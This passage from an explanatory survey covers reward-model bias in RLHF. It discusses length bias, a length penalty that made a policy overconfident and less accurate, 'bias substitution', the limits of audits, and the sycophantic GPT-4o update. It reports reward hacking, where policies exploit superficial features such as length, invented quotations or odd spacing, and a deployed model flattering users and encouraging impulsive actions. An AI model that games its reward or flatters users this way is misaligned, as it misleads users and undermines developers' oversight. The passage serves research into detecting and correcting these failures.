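- length: 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.8
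- confidence: (−0.5) × 1 + 1 × 0.4 = −0.1.

Training makes the answers slightly less confident even though the reward favours confidence. The reward favours length more strongly, so training produces longer answers, which tend to be hesitant.

Suppose the developer notices the long answers and removes the length weight from the reward. The averages become −0.2 for length and 0.4 for confidence, so this correction has raised average confidence by half a standard deviation. A test of the corrected reward model would show a length weight of zero and an unchanged confidence weight of 0.4.

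The direction of this side effect depends on the starting model. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5, the same correction would lower average confidence from 0.9 to 0.4. If they were uncorrelated, confidence would stay at 0.4.

Small sensitivities grow because the formula divides by β. Suppose the standard deviation of length is 80 words and a reward model adds 0.05 points for every 80 extra words. On the Bradley-Terry scale, people would then choose the longer answer 51% of the time, a preference few tests could detect. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy's answers are 80 words longer on average.

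The formula is most useful when fine-tuning changes the policy only modestly. Real rewards are not linear, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. The further the policy moves from the starting model, the less well we can predict its answers from correlations in the starting model's answers. In Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, for example, the policy moved the robot's joints far faster than anything in the training data.

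### Length in early RLHF experiments

Researchers had long noticed that answers get longer during RLHF, but most treated this as a side effect of the algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They fine-tuned Llama-7B, a small open model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They used three sets of preference data:

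- WebGPT, 19,600 examples of answers to general questions, labelled by people
- Stack, 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, labelled by the number of upvotes
- RLCD, 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, in which a language model wrote the worse reply on instruction.

The team grouped the answers by length into 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the reward gain at equal length. The rest of the gain comes from the shift towards lengths with higher rewards.

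| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT figure of 2% is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore trained another policy with three times the usual KL penalty, which kept its answers closer in length to the starting model's. For that policy, the share was 15%, which is still low. Stack answers were already close to the maximum length before training, which limited how much reward the policy could gain by writing longer answers.

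Like the regression adjustments described earlier, this calculation counts any reward for the extra facts in a longer answer as an effect of length, so the 98% for WebGPT is an upper estimate of the effect of length alone.

#### Rewarding nothing but length

A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the reward itself. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

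which is highest when an answer has the target length L. They set L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models acting as judges then compared the resulting policies with the starting model on 500 test prompts per dataset. The table also includes a policy that writes eight answers and returns the longest.

| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
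|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that measures only length reproduced almost all of the improvement. Training on length must have changed something else that the judges valued, because a preference for long answers doesn't explain the last row. On WebGPT, answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won more often than the longest of eight answers, which averaged 141.

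Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetition and padding are unlikely under the starting model, so the penalty discourages them, and the model can reach the target by writing more descriptively instead. When the team removed the penalty, the WebGPT and RLCD answers became much longer but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons. Their explanation is consistent with the drift formula, which predicts that rewarding length will also make answers more descriptive if the starting model's long answers are usually more descriptive.

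#### Attempts to stop the growth

The team also tried to keep answers short while training on the learned reward. On WebGPT, a larger KL penalty reduced the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the policy won only 45% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. Rescaling the rewards during training produced answers averaging 128 tokens and a 49% win rate. A direct penalty on length prevented the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. In all the successful runs, answers were still longer than before training and earned less reward than with ordinary PPO.

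Removing the length bias from the preference data was also difficult. Balancing the WebGPT pairs so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

These results come from small 2023 reward models, and newer ones respond much less to length. The results still show that a single superficial feature can account for most of what a policy learns from a reward model, and that suppressing it can reduce quality. Singhal and colleagues did not measure which other features changed when they suppressed length.

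### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues did measure other features. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the Llama-based Skywork V2 reward model, using GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted a length penalty from each reward:

corrected reward = reward − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

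The experiment used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs of 600 steps at each setting. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by 8 points.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Match between confidence and correctness (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

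The policy became more confident, but it also became less accurate on TriviaQA, which consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU did not change. Its stated confidence became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, as measured by the AUC.

The length penalty worked as designed, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered it a success. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern reward bias substitution. They argue that removing one way of earning reward directs the policy towards others that correlate with it. Hedges add tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and earlier tests had shown that this reward model already strongly prefers direct statements.

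Because the researchers set λ themselves, the comparison is an experiment, and it shows that the penalty caused the changes. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's levels, while training with it produced a policy worse than the starting model. The penalty therefore did not merely outweigh a reward that would have improved accuracy.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. In the worked example, suppose the reward gives no weight to length or confidence and the developer adds a length penalty of 1 point per standard deviation. Average length falls to −1 and average confidence still rises to 0.5. Pressure to be brief could therefore explain the result on its own. This matters because the Skywork model had shown only a weak preference for length among answers to the same prompt, so a penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens may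 have created a bias against length instead of removing a bias towards it. Repeating the runs with a reward model that doesn't favour directness would help separate the two explanations. If confidence still rose, the cause would be the pressure to be brief.

The loss of accuracy also has more than one possible cause. A model that writes less may skip the reasoning that leads to the right answer, which would hurt open questions more than multiple-choice ones. The experiment covers one policy with 3 billion parameters, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that substitution can happen in ordinary RLHF, but not how often.

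#### Sycophancy

Sycophancy followed a different pattern. In a separate study, Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). When the researchers asked for a simple verdict instead, endorsement had no reliable association with length.

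By the drift formula, a length penalty should then make open-ended replies more sycophantic. In the GRPO experiment, however, the rate at which the policy gave way to the user did not change significantly. The two studies used different models and different measures of sycophancy, so their results don't contradict each other. But a correlation between two features in one set of answers is not enough to predict the effect of a given training run.

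### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues compare the optimal policy for the original reward with the optimal policy for the corrected reward. They look at how the average true reward changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes too.

| Average true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
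| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO experiment counts as harmful substitution when TriviaQA accuracy is used as a proxy for the true reward. A silent non-op changes the reward model's scores but has no visible effect on the average answer, usually because the policy was barely exploiting the feature.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker one would work. It can also happen because the feature is partly informative, so removing it also removes the reward for something useful. To investigate, a developer can apply the correction at several strengths and measure the true reward each time. If the true reward falls even with a weak correction, the problem is the choice of feature.

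Lamparth and colleagues add a class for corrections whose outcome depends on the audit data used to estimate them. The same method might succeed when a developer fits it to answers rated by people but overcorrect when fitted to answers rated by a language model.

Oddly, the classification counts any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even if the change is an improvement. If length and confidence were positively correlated, correcting length would also reduce inflated confidence, and a rise in true reward would still be classed as a "contaminated" success. The direction and size of each change are therefore more informative than the label.

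### Why audit data cannot reveal the outcome

Many corrections fit a straight line to the audit data and subtract the part of the reward that a feature explains. If g is the feature's coefficient in that fit, then

corrected reward = reward − g · feature.

Refitting the line on the same data gives a coefficient of exactly zero for the corrected feature and leaves the others unchanged, so the correction passes an audit of that feature by construction. The coefficient may not be zero on a trained policy's answers, because a line that fits one set of answers may not fit another. Even if it stays at zero, other features can change, as in the worked example.

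Lamparth and colleagues prove that a better audit score would not solve the problem. Their theorem covers every score that depends only on the original reward, the corrected reward, the true reward and the listed features of the audit answers. Ranking accuracy, correlations with length, RewardBench and RM-Bench are all such scores. The theorem holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audit answer, which no real auditor does. For some combinations of reward model, correction and audit data, there are still four starting policies that lead to four different outcomes.

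#### The idea of the proof

The proof uses normally distributed features and linear rewards, as in the worked example. It relies on keeping the audit data the same while the starting policy varies, which is possible because audit data are usually a fixed collection of answers, often written by other models.

A simplified version has three features: length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward equals accuracy, β is 1, and the correction removes a weight of 1 from length. By the drift formula, the correction changes the average of every other feature by the negative of that feature's covariance with length under the starting policy.

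| Starting policy | Covariance of confidence with length | Covariance of accuracy with length | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and audit data, so each audit score is the same across rows. Only the starting policy differs. Under policy C, long answers tend to be more accurate and less confident, so a correction that favours shorter answers lowers accuracy and raises confidence.

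Even with a fixed starting policy, ranking accuracy does not determine how far the policy drifts. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but doubles every shift in the drift formula. Corrections often change the scale of the rewards as well as their order, so they can increase or reduce drift through a change in scale that ranking accuracy does not measure.

#### How much the theorem rules out

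The theorem proves that no audit score can guarantee a successful correction for every possible starting policy. It doesn't show that failures are common or that audit scores are uninformative in practice, and a score that predicted the outcome 95% of the time would be consistent with it. There is some evidence that the problem also occurs in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

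The result also depends on the audit answers not coming from the starting policy. If they did, the audit data would show the covariances in the table. A developer could then estimate the drift before training by sampling many answers to each prompt, weighting each by exp(reward/β), and comparing the weighted averages of length, confidence and accuracy under the two rewards. With a small β, a few answers would carry nearly all the weight and the estimate would be poor. The method would also miss answers that the starting policy almost never writes. But it takes far less compute than a training run, and it could reveal a strong correlation such as the one between length and confidence.

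#### Measurements that suffice

According to a second theorem, an audit can identify the outcome if it also covers answers from both the policy optimised for the original reward and the one optimised for the corrected reward. This is true almost by definition, because the classes depend on changes in the true reward and in the spurious features, so measuring those changes is enough to determine the class. Measuring them is hard because it requires a good stand-in for the true reward and a list of the spurious features.

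The practical advice is more useful than the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction should

- use the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run and examine the answers
- track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever feature the correction targets
- report how the correction changes the scale of the rewards
- repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

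The method's main weakness is that it detects changes only in the features on its list. Tracking length, confidence and sycophancy would not reveal a drift towards invented quotations or triple spaces between words, both of which the automatic searches found to raise rewards. Lamparth and colleagues accept that finding no substitution means only that none occurred among the features measured. They also compare only averages, which would not change if training made half the answers much more confident and the other half much less so.

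### What published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough to establish that its mitigation succeeded. Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting. For two of these five, the evidence comes from the reviewers' own best-of-n re-tests. One of those re-tests covered Fein and colleagues' projection method, which Lamparth co-developed. Twelve works reported better results after training a policy or selecting answers, but did not report changes in a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of a policy's answers.

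None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. Lamparth and colleagues also cite precedents outside language models, such as image classifiers that were trained to ignore one misleading cue and came to rely more heavily on another.

The lack of evidence in the survey does not show failure, and the twelve works with better answers may well include real successes. The standard is also demanding, since it was written after most of these works and requires measurements that no common benchmark provides.

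#### Policies trained on causal rewards

The conditional penalty from Wang, Zhao and colleagues, one of the causal training methods described earlier, made fine-tuned policies much less likely to repeat the stock phrase "Yes, you are right." But counting one phrase does not show whether the policies began to flatter users in other words, which is where substitution would be most likely to appear.

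Their film and restaurant review experiments are more informative because they report accuracy as well as bias. The conditional penalty reduced bias on both kinds of review, but accuracy rose for restaurant reviews that mention price and fell for film reviews that mention music. If accuracy represents the true reward, the first result is either a success or a contaminated success, and the second is either overcorrection or harmful substitution. To tell which, we would need to measure how the policy responds to other misleading concepts in the same reviews.

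The policy trained with Kim, Oh and Lee's retrained reward model gave much shorter answers and won more comparisons. These results could mean that the policy improved or that it became more overconfident. Dropping hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer, and a judge that prefers confident answers would reward the policy for doing so. Checking the policy's accuracy and stated confidence on factual questions, as in the GRPO experiment, would help distinguish the two explanations.

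None of this makes the causal methods worse than other corrections. They train a reward model to be invariant to one or more features, and they can succeed at this while the policy changes in other ways. In the worked example, the corrected reward is perfectly invariant to length, but confidence still rises.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a reward going wrong in a deployed model is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing it to ChatGPT users on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

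OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably pushed the model towards sycophancy.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal deducts 0.3 points for undeserved agreement and the user ratings add 0.5. On the primary signal alone, training discourages undeserved agreement. If the two signals have equal weight, the combined effect is

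0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.1,

and training encourages it. Neither signal has changed, and the ratings may improve the reward in other respects, since a thumbs-down often identifies a real fault.

#### Why the tests missed it

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. It has since called this the wrong decision and said that it would add such evaluations and treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

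The trial with users is the most instructive part because it tested answers written by the new model, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. It failed because nobody was tracking the feature that had changed. It also relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had entered the reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would probably do well. Testing a model on its own answers helps only if the measure of quality doesn't share the reward's bias.

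#### What the case can support

The episode is not a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and introduced more recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the problem may have come from the combination. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which is consistent with its later account but no more specific. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to train versions with and without the new signal while keeping everything else the same, and it reported no such comparison in either statement.

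OpenAI was adding a source of information, not correcting a known bias, so this also isn't bias substitution in the strict sense. But in both, a change to the reward that looked good on the measured features altered the balance of pressures on a feature that developers weren't measuring.

### Attributing drift to its causes

Comparing policies before and after a change shows which features moved, but a developer also needs to know why. The closed-form optimum offers a starting point. As β falls and the policy moves away from the starting model, the average of any feature changes at the rate

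d(average of feature j) / d(1/β) = Cov(feature j, reward),

where the covariance is taken over the current policy's answers to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Features that go with high reward become more common, whether or not they cause it. Biologists describe natural selection with a similar equation, in which traits that go with more offspring spread.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the covariance is a sum with one term for each weight. The terms for the original reward in the worked example are as follows.

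| Source of pressure | Effect on length | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on length | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Weight on confidence | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Total | +0.8 | −0.1 |

The reward puts two strong pressures on confidence that nearly cancel, so the total is close to zero. A developer who looked only at totals would conclude that the reward barely affects confidence. With the separate parts, the developer can see both pressures and predict that removing the length weight will raise confidence by 0.5.

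Like regression adjustment, this division is reliable only if the list of features is complete. The equation describes the path of exact optima, which PPO and GRPO only approximate. In a real run, details of the algorithm, such as how it samples answers and rescales rewards, can also affect which features spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) addresses the same problem for actual training runs. The paper, co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, and hope that identifying the pressures behind them will let developers remove the cause.

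Length, stated confidence and agreement with the user are traits in the same sense, so the framework is a natural candidate for measuring how a biased reward shifts them. To be useful here, it would have to separate the reward's direct effect on a feature from its effect through a correlated feature. Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty runs would be a good test. A successful decomposition would show how much of the rise in confidence came from the length penalty and how much from the reward model's preference for direct statements. Researchers could then check the result by removing that preference and training again.
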